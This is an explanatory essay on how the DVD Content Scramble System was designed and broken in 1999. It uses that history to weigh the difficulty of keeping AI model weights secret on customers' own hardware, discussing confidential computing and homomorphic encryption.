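# The Content Scramble System and its 1999 break as a precedent for protecting model weights on customers' hardware

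## The problem of secret data on a machine its owner does not control

The Content Scramble System (CSS) is the encryption and licensing scheme that the film and electronics industries introduced around 1996 to control the playback and copying of films on DVD. Each protected disc held a scrambled film, and each licensed player contained a secret key that helped unscramble it. The players belonged to the people who bought them. In the autumn of 1999, programmers publicly broke CSS.

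AI companies have since taken on a similar problem. In December 2026 Amazon announced, in *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership* (2026), that customers of its cloud division AWS could for the first time run Claude, a family of AI models from the company Anthropic, inside their own data centres. Models from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, are becoming available in the same way, according to Business Quarter's *AWS expands on-premises enterprise AI capabilities* (2026). Such a model is essentially a very large file of numbers. Its owner wants to keep that file secret from everyone, now including the organisation whose building houses it, and the DVD is an obvious but discouraging precedent for doing so.

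### Encryption, keys and the three states of data

Encryption uses a key, which is a string of bits, to turn readable data (the plaintext) into a scrambled version (the ciphertext). Anyone who has the key can turn the ciphertext back. A key of n bits is one of 2ⁿ possible keys, so each added bit doubles the work of trying them all. At 128 bits there are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ keys, far too many for any existing computer to search. Designers of good ciphers publish their method and invite experts to attack it; only the key has to stay secret. A thief who wants a well-encrypted file will therefore usually find it easier to look for the key, or to wait until somebody who has the key unlocks the file, than to attack the cipher.

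*A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022), by an industry group called the Confidential Computing Consortium, sorts data into three states: at rest (in storage), in transit (crossing a network) and in use (while a processor works on it). Encryption is routine for the first two, but data in use is harder to protect. Kerner (2026), in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*, illustrates the three states with a customer's question to an AI model. Disk encryption protects the company's database, and TLS, the protocol behind secure web pages, protects the question as it crosses the network, but the question sits in memory as plaintext while the model processes it. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *confidential computing* describes the same gap, in which unauthorised people may read or change data while a cloud service processes it in clear text.

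The supervisor has in mind organisations that lost direct control of their data when they moved it onto somebody else's computers. A model owner who ships weights to a customer loses control in the same way, though here the supplier's data is on the customer's computer.

In the textbook case for encryption, the sender and receiver trust each other and want to keep out a third person listening on the line. With a film on a DVD, or a model in a customer's data centre, the receiver is the person the sender wants to keep out. The machine must be able to decrypt the data without letting its owner do so. A cipher alone cannot ensure this, because anyone who can read everything inside the machine can also read the key.

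### What model weights are, and why nobody can take back a stolen copy

A neural network, the kind of program behind Claude and ChatGPT, consists mostly of multiplication and addition. Each unit takes input numbers x₁, x₂, … xₙ, computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ, and passes the sum through a simple function to the next layer of units. The numbers w are the weights. Training is the long and expensive process of adjusting them until the network's outputs are good. *Confidential Inference Systems*, published in June 2025 by Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs, estimates that the largest models have between hundreds of billions and a few trillion weights.

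Anyone with the weights, the architecture (the order in which the operations run) and suitable hardware can run the model without anything else from the training. At one byte per weight, a model with a trillion weights takes up one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

Stolen weights cannot be revoked the way a bank cancels a stolen card number or a company changes a stolen password. The theft leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice it. An owner who does notice cannot delete the thief's copy or know how many more exist. Training a new model does not disable the old one, which keeps working on the thief's hardware without the owner's filters, monitoring or prices. About the only thing that helps the owner is the passage of time, since a better model eventually makes the stolen one less valuable.

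Stolen weights are a long-term concern even if they are encrypted. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list "harvest now, decrypt later" among the risks, in which a thief stores the ciphertext and waits for the key to leak or for an advance in computing or mathematics that breaks the cipher.

For most models, the loss from a theft is commercial. The theft of a model with dangerous capabilities would also harm people other than its owner. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also cite a scale of five security levels from the research organisation RAND, which recommends the top two for these models. Systems at the fourth level can withstand theft attempts by leading cyber-capable institutions, and systems at the fifth can withstand attempts by the most capable nation-states.

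### Why customers want the model on their own premises

A model owner could avoid most of this problem by keeping the weights on machines it controls and answering queries over the internet, which is how most people use these models. Some customers can't or don't want to use a model that way.

Some customers are legally required to keep certain kinds of data on their premises. Amazon gives the examples of public bodies, heavily regulated industries and countries with strict data sovereignty laws. It names the Turkish bank Akbank and the oil company Petrobras among the organisations looking to bring Claude on site. Wheatley (2026), in *AWS and Anthropic bring frontier AI to customers' on-premises environments*, lists customer support and risk management as Akbank's uses for the model, and gives local rules about where data is kept as a reason for the private set-up. Business Quarter adds that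 likely customers include healthcare, regulated research and companies whose rules make it hard to send source code outside.

Other customers could legally send their data out but would rather not. Banks, for example, hold client documents and details of unannounced deals. *Farsight & Ornn bring AI compute in-house for banks* (Bacudo, 2026) describes a product aimed at this worry and at many banks' dependence on the prices, capacity and product decisions of a few hosted model providers. Trust has not been improving either. Kerner reported in September 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic had both just faced public disputes over what their systems saw and kept from customers.

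Cost is another reason to bring AI work in house. Bryan Cantrill, the technology chief of Oxide Computer, ranked it first in an interview for *Model plane shifts on-prem as agentic AI favors owning compute* (Knight, 2026), with control over data a close second. Oxide sells racks of computers for customers' own data centres, so Cantrill has an interest in this being true.

Cantrill expects many of these customers to choose open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, so there is no secret to protect. The problem remains for customers who want a model whose owner keeps the weights private. In a design guide for such deployments, the chip maker NVIDIA describes a choice between access over the internet, which protects the model owner's property, and running open weights on the customer's machines, which protects the customer's data. NVIDIA's proposal is meant to protect both. The weights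 arrive encrypted, and only a protected part of the machine's memory ever holds them in readable form.

### Why a model must be decrypted before it can run

A player must decrypt a film before anyone can watch it, and a processor must likewise decrypt a model's weights before computing with them if they were encrypted with an ordinary cipher. Suppose one weight is 3 and the input is 5, so the network needs their product, 15. If the cipher turns the 3 into 8,114, multiplying by 5 gives 40,570, which decrypts to garbage instead of 15. Pattern Labs and Anthropic state the general rule that the computation requires full access to the inputs, the outputs and the weights.

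Homomorphic encryption, a family of ciphers that allow arithmetic on encrypted data, is the one known way around the rule. Given Enc(a) and Enc(b), the encrypted forms of two numbers, a computer can, without decrypting either, produce a ciphertext that decrypts to a + b or a × b. A neural network can be computed with additions and multiplications, using approximations for its other steps, so in principle a machine could run a model that it cannot decrypt. In June 2025 Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged that the technique was not yet mature enough for the scale and speed that AI needs.

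That judgement is a year and a half old, but it still holds. In February 2026, *Cachemir* (Yu, Soto and colleagues, 2026) cut the time for a model with eight billion parameters to just under 100 seconds per token (a word or a piece of one). At that speed, an answer of 300 tokens would take about eight hours. On ordinary processors, *Cachemir* ran 49 and 67 times as fast as two methods from 2025. In September, *Feasibility of Homomorphic Inference for a Genomic Foundation Model* (2026) reported a complete encrypted run of a 12-block model on one genetic example, 103 tokens long. The run took 1.86 hours on one graphics processor (GPU) and needed help from the client's computer.

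The fastest of these results, from November, is in *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026). Its system took 21.6 seconds on eight GPUs for an eight-billion-parameter model to read a prompt of 128 encrypted tokens, which is only the first stage of producing an answer. On a much smaller and older language model, it took 24.6 seconds on a single GPU, compared with 602 seconds reported for a 2025 method. With gains like that, encrypted computation may become usable for small models sooner than one would expect from these times. But the models that owners most want to protect can be a hundred or more times larger than the eight-billion-parameter model, and their users expect an answer in seconds.

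For a model owner, the main difficulty with this research, more than its speed, is that it protects the customer's inputs rather than the weights. Yu and colleagues assume a server that holds the weights in plaintext and a customer who sends an encrypted question. The weights stay secret from the customer only because they never leave the server. *TurboFHE* likewise encrypts the inputs and leaves the weights readable.

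Protecting weights on a customer's machine would mean reversing the arrangement and encrypting the weights themselves. This takes more computation, because multiplying two encrypted numbers requires a demanding extra step that multiplying an encrypted number by a plain one does not. In the basic scheme, the answers also come out encrypted under the same key as the weights. A customer who holds that key can decrypt the weights. If the model owner holds it instead, every answer has to go back to the owner for decryption, and the customer wanted the model on site to avoid sending such data out. More elaborate schemes split the key between the two parties, which adds further overhead.

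So for now the weights have to be decrypted somewhere on the deployer's premises. The industry does this in a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor that the hardware seals off from the rest of the machine, and releases the key only after the hardware has sent a signed statement of what is running there. This is far faster than homomorphic encryption, but it makes the secrecy of the weights depend on hardware in somebody else's possession.

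### Three adversaries

An outside thief trying to take the weights starts with no access and has to break in, usually over a network. The model owner and the deployer both want to stop the thief, and both can patch software, monitor traffic and cut off the intruder's access.

A dishonest employee already has some access, perhaps a password or a pass to the machine room, which makes the employee more dangerous. But the employer can still resist by keeping logs, requiring two people for sensitive steps, and noticing when a server is missing.

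The owner of the machine faces none of this. Nobody at the site will raise the alarm, because the site belongs to the adversary. The owner can open the case, attach instruments and try again next month, and may be able to buy another machine if an experiment destroys the first. This third adversary is the subject here. CSS had to withstand the same kind of adversary, because every customer with a DVD player was in the same position.

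In the case of AI, "owner" has to be read loosely. Under the arrangement that Amazon describes, the customer supplies the space and power, and AWS installs and operates the machines. A bank with such a system does not run it and may not have an administrator's password, but the machines are in the bank's building. For keeping the weights secret, physical custody matters more than who legally owns the machines.

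Most deployers, including banks, have contracts to honour and a good deal to lose by stealing a model. A model owner still has to plan for the worst case, partly because a few customers may be governments with their own reasons to want the weights, and partly because a thief who takes over the machine room, or a technician who takes a bribe, can do much of what the machine's owner could. The Confidential Computing Consortium groups all of them as "owner/operator/pwner", where "pwner" is hacker slang for someone who has seized control of a machine. Pattern Labs and Anthropic likewise assume an attacker who controls everything outside the sealed-off part of the processor.

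The break of CSS may show that encrypted weights cannot stay secret on a deployer's hardware, or only that CSS was badly built. On the first view, a better design would only have delayed the break, because every player contained a key and had an owner with time and tools. On the second view, CSS fell because of particular mistakes, and we can infer little from its break about a system that avoids them. If the first view is right, well-designed successors should have lost their keys as well.

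Whether the data can stay secret also depends on how strictly secrecy is defined. The Confidential Computing Consortium concedes that there is no "absolute security". Its stated aim is that an attack by the machine's owner should not be "economically or logically viable", and it adds that nation states may judge viability differently from everyone else.

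## 1996: How the Content Scramble System was designed to work

### What the studios wanted

VHS tapes lose quality each time they are copied, but digital files do not. In the mid-1990s the film studios wanted to sell films on DVD, but they refused to release any until there was a way to prevent copying. According to *Declaration of John J. Hoy* (Hoy, 1999), they worried that people would copy rented or borrowed discs, that films would spread over the internet, and that pirated discs would compete with the real ones. Hoy was president of the DVD Copy Control Association (DVD CCA), which licenses the Content Scramble System (CSS), and he made the declaration for a lawsuit against people who had published code that broke CSS.

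The studios did not make players, so they had to negotiate with the companies that did. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Memorandum & Order* (2009), from a later dispute over DVD-copying software, the electronics and computer companies wanted a system that would add little to the cost of their products. Moradzadeh, a lawyer at the chip maker Intel, explained in *Licensing Requirements for the CSS DVD Copy Protection Method* (1997) that Intel did not want DVD playback to make a family's computer noticeably more expensive. Intel therefore pressed for permission to unscramble DVDs in software, without a special chip. The studios agreed, with conditions, so some of the secret keys would be stored in ordinary programs on ordinary computers.

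The Japanese manufacturers Toshiba and Matsushita developed CSS. Hoy dates the invention to July 1996 and the first licences to about 31 October. The studios began selling DVDs to consumers in early 1997, according to the US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Opinion* in a case the studios brought in 2000. Matsushita handled the licensing at first. The film, electronics and computer industries formed DVD CCA in December 1998, but it did not take over the daily licensing until December 1999, after the break.

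The CSS specification, which the California court quotes, set the modest aim of stopping "casual users" from copying films without permission. The licence likewise referred to "reasonable" protection. Hoy's list of worries goes well beyond that aim and includes commercial piracy. Even the modest aim was harder to meet than it sounds, because one skilled person can write a program that any casual user can run.

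### Encryption, drive authentication and regions

CSS encrypted the films, controlled which programs could read a disc in a computer's drive, and limited where in the world a disc would play.

The encryption made a film unwatchable without keys, and only companies that signed the CSS licence could get them. The licence bound manufacturers to a long list of design rules. The rules in Moradzadeh's summary include adding an anti-copying signal to most analogue video outputs, keeping unscrambled video off digital outputs, and giving users no way to save a film to their hard drive. Encryption alone could not have enforced any of these rules, since a machine that can unscramble a film to show it can also record it. The studios therefore used the keys to get manufacturers to sign, and relied on the contract to enforce the rules.

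Encryption alone does not prevent copying, because a licensed player would also play a bit-for-bit copy of the scrambled film and its encrypted keys. CSS therefore kept keys in a part of the disc that is normally inaccessible, and the licence prohibited drives from playing CSS films from recordable discs.

Computers needed a further measure because the drive and the player program often come from different companies. When a drive detects a CSS disc, it locks the contents until the program has completed an exchange of encrypted messages with it. David Touretzky, a Carnegie Mellon University computer scientist who testified for one of the people DVD CCA had sued, says in *Declaration of David S. Touretzky in Support of Motion for Summary Judgement* (2001) that this exchange uses one of 32 initial keys. During the exchange, the drive and the program also agree on a temporary key. The drive uses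 it to encrypt the disc and title keys before sending them to the program, so that anyone tapping the connection cannot use them. Stand-alone players skip this exchange because the designers saw no need to protect the wiring inside a single box.

In the exchange, the drive verifies only that the program has a secret, not which program it is. As Touretzky points out, an authorised program can unlock the drive and an unauthorised one can then take over without the drive detecting the change.

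The CSS rules divided the world into six regions. A disc could carry the codes of one or more regions, but a player belonged to exactly one and had to refuse discs not coded for that region. Moradzadeh writes that the studios requested this restriction because a summer film might open in July in the United States and in December in Australia, and because the rights to a film often belonged to different owners in different countries.

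### One disc in one player

The company that prepares a disc scrambles each film file with a title key. It then encrypts the title keys with a disc key, and stores the disc key on the disc about 400 times, each time encrypted with a different player key. The player keys are not on the disc. A hardware player stores them in a chip, and a software player hides them in its code.

Stevenson (1999), in *Cryptanalysis of Contents Scrambling System*, describes what happens when a player receives a disc. Frank Stevenson, a programmer, worked from source code that somebody had posted anonymously. The steps are these:

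1. The player reads the disc-key block, which is the table of encrypted copies of the disc key. Suppose its player key belongs to entry 213. It decrypts that entry and gets a candidate disc key: K_d = D(entry 213, player key), where D is the decryption function.
2. The player checks the candidate. The block starts with a check value, which is the disc key encrypted with itself. If the player decrypts the check value with K_d and gets K_d back, it has the right key. Otherwise it tries another of its player keys.
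3. The player uses the disc key to decrypt the title key, K_t.
4. The player uses the title key to unscramble the film, one 2,048-byte sector at a time. The first 128 bytes of a scrambled sector remain readable, and the player combines some of them with K_t to get the key for the rest of that sector.

The player then decompresses and shows the video. Some sectors are not scrambled. According to Moradzadeh's diagram of the system, the designers limited the scrambling so that software could keep up.

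The chain of keys saved space. A film takes up several gigabytes, so a separate encrypted version for each player key would have filled hundreds of discs. A disc key is only five bytes long, and 400 encrypted copies of it take up about two kilobytes. This let every manufacturer's players use the same disc, but it also meant that any one leaked player key would open every disc on the market. In *DVD Encryption Broken*, a short and scathing account of the design, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier (1999) called this a "global secret".

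The block has room for a check value and 408 encrypted disc keys. It occupies one sector of 2,048 bytes, and every item in it is five bytes long, so it can hold at most 409 items (2,045 bytes). Stevenson lists a check value followed by 409 encrypted disc keys, and Touretzky also gives 409 as the number of player keys, but that figure must include the check value. Stevenson had not seen the official documents, and Hoy, who was in a position to know, says only "approximately 400".

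Touretzky and Stevenson agree that the file on each disc holds only the disc key, encrypted separately with each of the 400 player keys. Hoy's 1999 declaration is less reliable on this point. It describes the file as containing the 400 "master keys", another name for player keys. If that were literally true, the disc would carry the secrets that were supposed to protect it.

### Who received the player keys

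Hoy testified that each licensee received its own set of keys, from the roughly 400 that the designers had set aside at the start. Schneier wrote that every DVD player had a unique key, but Hoy must be right, because there were far too few keys for that. By 2000, according to the US District Court for the Southern District of New York, more than five million American households owned a DVD player. If the keys were spread evenly, about 12,500 of those households would have shared each one. Touretzky adds that different products had different keys, so a manufacturer may have used a separate key for each model. Either way, someone who extracted a key from one player had the key to thousands of others.

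The licence (attached to Hoy (2000), *Reply Decl. of John J. Hoy*) was strict about how manufacturers looked after these keys. A company had to store the secret documents in a locked safe, in a secure room where employees signed in and out, and could not photocopy them. No more than three employees per category of product could see the keys, and the company could replace one of them only if that person died, fell seriously ill, left or moved to unrelated work. Companies also received only the parts of the design they needed. A firm making chips for stand-alone players, for example, learned how to unscramble a film but not how to scramble one. Breaking the rules on access could cost $1 million per violation, while the licence itself cost only one million yen (about $10,000) per category, with no royalties.

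The manufacturer kept the key in a safe, but it also put the key in every copy of the product it sold to the public. In hardware players, the key was at least inside a chip. Moradzadeh wrote in September 1997 that the general rules for making hardware hard to tamper with were still being prepared, such as a rule that clipping a wire should not defeat the protection.

On paper, the rules already required software players to hide the keys and the algorithm so well that only a professional with specialised training and high-end laboratory equipment could be expected to expose them. Taking the program apart instruction by instruction was not supposed to reveal them. According to Hoy, licensees received examples of suitable techniques.

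But nobody checked a program before it went on sale. After that, the licensing body or a studio could inspect it and, if its secrets were badly hidden, go to court to stop its sale. If hacking tools improved so much that a program became easy to open, the rules gave its maker a certain time to put a better version on sale, but this didn't change the copies that customers already had.

Schneier thought the approach was hopeless for software, because the computer's owner can run other programs to look for the key and the unscrambled film. In his experience, disguising the code delays an attacker by only a couple of weeks. That seems more realistic than the licence's description of the attacker as a professional in a laboratory, since the attacker's main tool, a debugger, is a program that runs on the same computer as the player.

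### The plan for a leaked key

The designers of CSS expected that a player key might leak, so they gave different products different keys. If a key became public, the studios could leave its entry out of the disc-key block on all future discs. A player with only that key could not decrypt those discs, while players with other keys would work as before.

This remedy does not protect existing discs, because a disc cannot be changed after it is pressed. The leaked key opens every older disc for good. By the time of the New York decision in 2000, the studios had released over 4,000 films on DVD in the United States and were adding more than 40 a month. If they had dropped a leaked key from new discs at that point, it would still have opened the existing discs of all 4,000 films. At 40 new films a month, it would have taken more than eight years for the films the key could not open to outnumber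 the ones it could. The studios could also leave the key's entry out of new pressings of old films, but this would not help much, because a person with the leaked key needs only one old disc of a film to make an unprotected copy.

Revoking a leaked key also harms people who have done nothing wrong. Everyone who owns a player with that key loses access to new films, which at the average above would affect 12,500 American households per key. A software company can fix this by releasing a new version with a new key, but the owner of a stand-alone player may have to buy another one.

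Stevenson says that each player had a small set of keys, so the loss of one would not necessarily disable it. But anyone who extracted one key from a player could probably extract the others too. To shut out the attacker, the studios would have to revoke the whole set, and the honest owners' players would stop working.

The more popular a player was, the harder it would have been to justify revoking its keys. The studios might well have tolerated a leaked key from a best-selling hardware player. They also couldn't respond to a leak they didn't know about, so an attacker who kept quiet could keep using a stolen key indefinitely.

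The studios revoked the key of Xing, a maker of software players, after it became public in 1999. Touretzky reports that they stopped including the key on new discs, and that players relying on it could not play new films. Because Xing's product was software, this was about the easiest case they could have faced. AACS, the later system for Blu-ray discs, gave each player its own keys so that revocation could be more precise.

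### Forty-bit keys and a secret algorithm

Every key in CSS was 40 bits long, which gives 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, possible keys, not many even in 1996. A computer testing a million keys a second would try them all in just under 13 days, and a hundred such computers would need about three hours. A 128-bit key would have had about 3 × 10²⁶ times as many possible values.

Schneier said he had no idea why the designers had chosen such a short key. Hoy answered in the reply declaration that the law left them no choice. At the time, the United States and many other industrialised countries prohibited the export of encryption with keys longer than 40 bits, and the industry wanted to sell DVD products worldwide. The licence required companies to obey American and Japanese export law, and they received the technical documents only after the Japanese government gave its approval. Stevenson, a critic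 of CSS, also attributes the key length to American export rules, and remarks that those rules were meant to keep exported encryption breakable.

Export law justifies the short keys but not the weak cipher, which turned out to be far easier to break than a 40-bit cipher has to be. Schneier doubted, though, that even triple-DES, a much stronger and well-tested cipher, would have saved CSS.

The designers chose to keep the algorithm secret, although export law did not require it and ciphers are usually published. According to the specification, the security of CSS "depends on the secrecy of its Keys and Algorithms". Hoy gives a legal reason for the secrecy, which is that an unpublished algorithm could count as a trade secret, giving the licensing body grounds to sue people who revealed it.

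To get that legal protection, the industry gave up the chance to have outside experts test the cipher before millions of players depended on it. They would probably have found its flaws quickly, as Stevenson did within days of the algorithm appearing on the internet. According to Touretzky, CSS "was not designed to withstand such scrutiny".

The secret was also hard to keep. By the end of 1999, hundreds of companies had signed the licence, and every player on sale contained the unscrambling algorithm in some form. If a player key leaked, the studios could leave it off new discs, but they could not replace a leaked algorithm, because the players people already owned could not run any other.

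## October and November 1999: How the system was broken

CSS was broken in stages over about a year. The first part to be broken was the exchange of messages by which a computer's DVD drive checks that it is dealing with an authorised program. Andreas Bogk, who knew most of the people involved, wrote on 1 January 2000 that code for this exchange had been circulating for almost a year (Bogk 2000, *Re: DeCSS Court Hearing Report*). An anonymous member of LiViD, a mailing list for people writing Linux video software, had posted it to the list. Bogk thought this code alone was enough to copy a disc, since it let a program read both the scrambled film and its encrypted keys. To watch the film without a licensed player, the programmers also needed the decryption algorithm and a player key, both of which were contained in every software player on the market.

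On 25 July 1999 a newcomer to LiViD asked why nobody was looking at software players. In the message, which Hoy quotes in the reply declaration, the newcomer wrote that they had four such players installed under Windows and that each could play all their discs.

Two people were already looking for a way to break CSS. *The Truth about the DVD Hack* (Kersey, 1999) reprints a joint statement by the two groups that broke it. dEZZY, a programmer in the group Drink or Die, had the idea in late summer 1998 but had no DVD drive to test it on. A German programmer had the same idea in early 1999. By their own account, they knew of each other but shared nothing, and both had working decryption code by mid-September. CSS discs had then been on sale for more than two years. If hardly anyone was trying to break the system for much of that time, its survival is weak evidence that it was strong.

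### The release of DeCSS

Most of what we know about the next few weeks comes from the Oslo first instance court's *Jon Johansen Court Decision* (2003), which draws on printouts of emails and online chats. Jon Johansen was a fifteen-year-old Norwegian who ran a chat channel about DVDs on computers. On 11 September he and someone called "mdx" discussed how to get at the algorithm by finding a player that protected its keys badly. On 22 September mdx sent him the decryption code. Its author, "the nomad", had reverse engineered a software player made by Xing, working out how it functioned from the finished program. *Court of Appeal Decision in Norwegian DVD Case* (Rieber-Mohn, 2004) adds that the nomad was German, so this was almost certainly the German of the joint statement.

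Also on 22 September, Drink or Die announced its own program, Speed Ripper, on LiViD, according to the *Informal DeCSS History Timeline*. Speed Ripper failed on some films, including *The Matrix*.

Johansen combined the nomad's code with code for the drive exchange, most of which a LiViD member named Derek Fawcus had written, and added a graphical interface. He told the nomad on 5 October that the program should be simple to use "by the average joe", and released it the next day as DeCSS. It ran on Windows and saved unencrypted copies of films, including *The Matrix*, to the hard disk.

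Norwegian newspapers credited Johansen with cracking DVD encryption. In *Universal City Studios v. Reimerdes*, the United States District Court for the Southern District of New York found that he and two people he had met online reverse engineered a player. But according to the joint statement, which Johansen signed, he had nothing to do with the cracking, and the Oslo findings fit that account better. He made the result usable by people who could not have produced it themselves.

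Johansen also uploaded the source code by mistake on 6 October and soon deleted it. He explained in court that the group did not want the licensing body to withdraw the Xing key, which would have disabled DeCSS. So the people who had just broken CSS took seriously its plan to withdraw leaked keys.

They did not have to worry for long. On 7 October a programmer named Brian Demsky wrote to Johansen about a program that was looking for all the other player keys by trying one possibility after another. It tested 2.5 million keys a second on a 450 MHz computer. At that rate, one computer would get through all 2⁴⁰ possible keys in about five days:

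2⁴⁰ ÷ 2,500,000 ≈ 440,000 seconds ≈ 5.1 days

On 9 October Demsky sent Johansen about 400 keys. One such computer should have taken longer to produce that many, so Demsky may have used several or improved the program.

Demsky's list does not seem to have circulated widely. The Register's *RealNetworks subsidiary's gaffe led to DVD crack* (1999), published on 4 November, reported that the group claimed just over 170 extra keys. Stevenson, whose analysis soon completed the break of CSS, told the United States District Court (2000) that when he began, the Linux developers still lacked enough player keys to decrypt every film.

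On 25 October someone anonymously posted the DeCSS source code to LiViD. This let anybody study the algorithm, which a few insiders had had for weeks. The nomad had emailed it to Fawcus on 12 September, and on 2 October Fawcus had confirmed on the list that it worked. Johansen was annoyed by the post, again because the code contained the Xing key, which the licensing body might revoke in response.

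Assange (1999), in *DVD cracks*, forwarded an item from the newsletter NTK that suggests a reason for the leak. Fawcus had published his part of the code under a free-software licence, which might have obliged the makers of DeCSS to publish the rest. But the timeline shows that he had already given them separate permission to use his code.

### Whether the aim was a Linux player

Johansen testified that he wanted to play DVDs on Linux, which nobody could do with a licensed player in the autumn of 1999. The Oslo first instance court accepted his explanation that many Linux programmers publish their source code, and so could not accept a licence that required them to keep player keys secret. Hoy answered that anyone could have had a licence for Linux on the same terms as existing licensees, but those were the terms these programmers could not accept. Bogk requested a licence from the Japanese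 company then handling them and received no reply.

The Linux motive is convincing for LiViD's members. One of them wrote, in a passage reprinted by Widescreen Review, "we are simply trying to view what we've paid good money to view". On 28 October, three days after the leak, Fawcus posted code and instructions that let the public play CSS discs on Linux for the first time. The nomad had also told Fawcus in the September email that he hoped the code would contribute to a Linux player.

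The evidence about Johansen's motive is mixed. He wrote DeCSS for Windows, preferred another free operating system to Linux, and as late as 26 October had not installed Linux on his computers. In one chat he looked forward to copying DVDs once DVD burners became cheaper. He said he chose Windows because Linux could not yet read the file system used on DVDs. The New York court noted substantial questions about his truthfulness. The Oslo court also had doubts, but did not find it proved that he intended to help people copy films illegally.

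Johansen may well have had more than one reason for working on DeCSS, but an attack on CSS did not require an intention to steal films. He said that he had bought the two films he tried DeCSS on, *The Matrix* and *The Fifth Element*, in ordinary shops. Customers who wanted to use their own discs in a way the licence did not allow had enough reason to break CSS, and once they had published their work, pirates could use it too.

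### How well Xing had hidden its key

The usual account is that CSS was broken because Xing forgot to protect its key. This account has two parts, and the evidence for one is much better than for the other.

It is beyond reasonable doubt that DeCSS used Xing's key. Hoy tested the version of 6 October by blanking out the Xing entry among the keys read from a disc, and the copied film would not play. When Hoy blanked out every entry except Xing's, it played properly. Touretzky, who testified for the other side in the same lawsuit, agrees that DeCSS relied on this key.

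The claim that Xing left the key unprotected has a narrower basis. The Oslo court relied on Johansen's testimony and a chat message that the nomad sent him on 24 September, and noted that it had no other evidence on the point. As a criminal court, it also had to give the defendant the benefit of any reasonable doubt. The press reports add little, since The Register was repeating what the group had told *Wired News*. This evidence all came originally from the people who extracted the key. They had no obvious reason to make their achievement sound easy, but saying that there had been no protection to break did help Johansen in court.

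Bogk thought that Xing's carelessness had only sped up the break and "had *not* been crucial for the success". Drink or Die also broke CSS, but this is weak evidence for his view because both groups had probably attacked the same badly protected player. When Fawcus examined the nomad's code on 2 October, he found that it used the same key as Speed Ripper. The two breaks therefore do not show how long a better-protected player would have resisted attack.

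I still expect Bogk to be right about the outcome, because at least three other software players were available and an attacker needed to break only the weakest.

### Stevenson's results

Until 25 October, an attacker who wanted more keys had to extract them from players or find them by brute force, as Demsky did. The leak allowed outsiders to examine the cipher. Stevenson testified that he soon saw it had serious weaknesses, and he posted his findings as he worked.

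On 27 October, Stevenson announced a weakness in the cipher that scrambled the films. The next day he described a way to derive all 400 or so player keys from one known key in five to ten minutes on an ordinary PC. He reported in *More on CSS*, an email of 30 October, that a "deluge" of player keys followed (Stevenson, 1999). By then he had also found that a disc key could be recovered without any player key, which was his most damaging result. His paper of 8 November brought the work together.

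According to the paper, recovering a disc key took about 2²⁵ steps, or 33.6 million. A cipher with a 40-bit key should require up to 2⁴⁰. The ratio is

2⁴⁰ ÷ 2²⁵ = 2¹⁵ = 32,768

so Stevenson's method needed about 33,000 times fewer steps than trying every key. A Pentium III, a common home processor of the time, finished in under 18 seconds at 450 MHz. Demsky's program would have needed about five days at the same clock speed for a complete search, roughly 24,000 times as long. In effect, the 40-bit keys gave the protection of 25-bit ones, which, as Stevenson pointed out, was far below what even the export rules permitted.

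The designers may have known how weak the cipher was. At a security conference in Berlin in September or early October 1999, before DeCSS came out, Bogk met an Intel engineer who had designed CSS's key management. Bogk asked whether 40 bits was a little weak. By his account, the engineer replied that the cipher used for the films could be broken in 2¹⁶ (about 65,000) steps, that the key management was among the stronger parts of the scheme, and that the DVD consortium knew all this. Stevenson's first result had the same figure. This is one man's recollection, written down some months later during a legal fight, so it should not carry much weight. If it is accurate, the industry was relying on the algorithm staying secret.

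### Why revocation could no longer help

The studios planned to leave any leaked player key off future discs, but this could work only while the other keys stayed secret. After 28 October, anyone with one player key and a PC could recover the rest within minutes, so the studios would have had to revoke all of them. NTK observed that this would turn every hardware player sold so far into "a pile of scrap iron". Revoking the Xing key stopped the original DeCSS from opening new discs, but by then an attacker could use any of about 400 others.

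Stevenson's result of 30 October would have defeated the system even if the studios had gone further and given every household a new player with a new secret key. His method used only information that every disc had to carry for players to work, so it did not matter which player keys existed or how well manufacturers guarded them. He wrote in the abstract of his paper that the films would remain exposed even if hardware stored the keys securely.

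Revocation had arguably failed earlier, on 9 October, when Johansen received Demsky's email, though the industry could not have known that then. It first learned of DeCSS during October, and by the end of the month the result was public and anyone could repeat it.

Later programs worked without player keys. Touretzky describes one, VobDec, that found a film's title key directly, and estimates that a modern computer in 2001 could do this in less than a minute.

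### Three failures, and what a better cipher would have fixed

It is easy to treat the break of CSS as a single event, but three things went wrong, and they had different remedies.

Xing's product exposed a player key. The designers had planned for this, and if nothing else had been wrong, revoking the key would have protected new films until someone extracted another.

Because the cipher was weak, attackers who obtained one key could recover all the others, and later attacks did not need the keys at all. The well-known technical remedy for this weakness was to use a published cipher that experts had tested, with a longer key.

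CSS needed a longer key as much as a better cipher. Demsky tried keys until they fitted, without using any flaw in the algorithm, and this works against any cipher whose keys are short enough. With a sound cipher and 40-bit keys, Stevenson would have had no shortcut, but Demsky could still have collected player keys in days or weeks. With 128-bit keys, Demsky's program would have needed around 4 × 10²⁴ years to try them all. Export law ruled out long keys in 1996, so the designers could have removed only part of this weakness.

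The design also let anyone with one player key open every disc. No cipher could have changed that, because even a 128-bit player key would have had to open every film on the market.

With a strong cipher and long keys, the studios would have kept their ability to revoke. Each time they revoked a key, the attackers would have had to go back to the players and find another badly hidden one. This might have gone on for years instead of ending in a quick defeat for the studios, though each leaked key would still have exposed their entire back catalogue.

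Even that would have protected only the keys. According to Touretzky, the earliest programs for copying DVDs let an authorised player do the decryption, then captured the pictures from the computer's video card. A stronger cipher would not have stopped these programs.

### Schneier's argument

Schneier objected in November 1999 that a software player must have the decrypted film, the key and the algorithm in the computer at some point. The computer's owner can use a debugger, a tool for watching a program as it runs, to find the algorithm, take the key or save the decrypted film. This objection would have held even if Xing had hidden its key well and the cipher had been perfect.

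Schneier adds that one person with the skill to do this can write a program that does it for everybody else. This had just happened with DeCSS. The nomad needed considerable skill to take apart Xing's player, but two weeks after Johansen received the code, anyone with Windows could use the resulting program.

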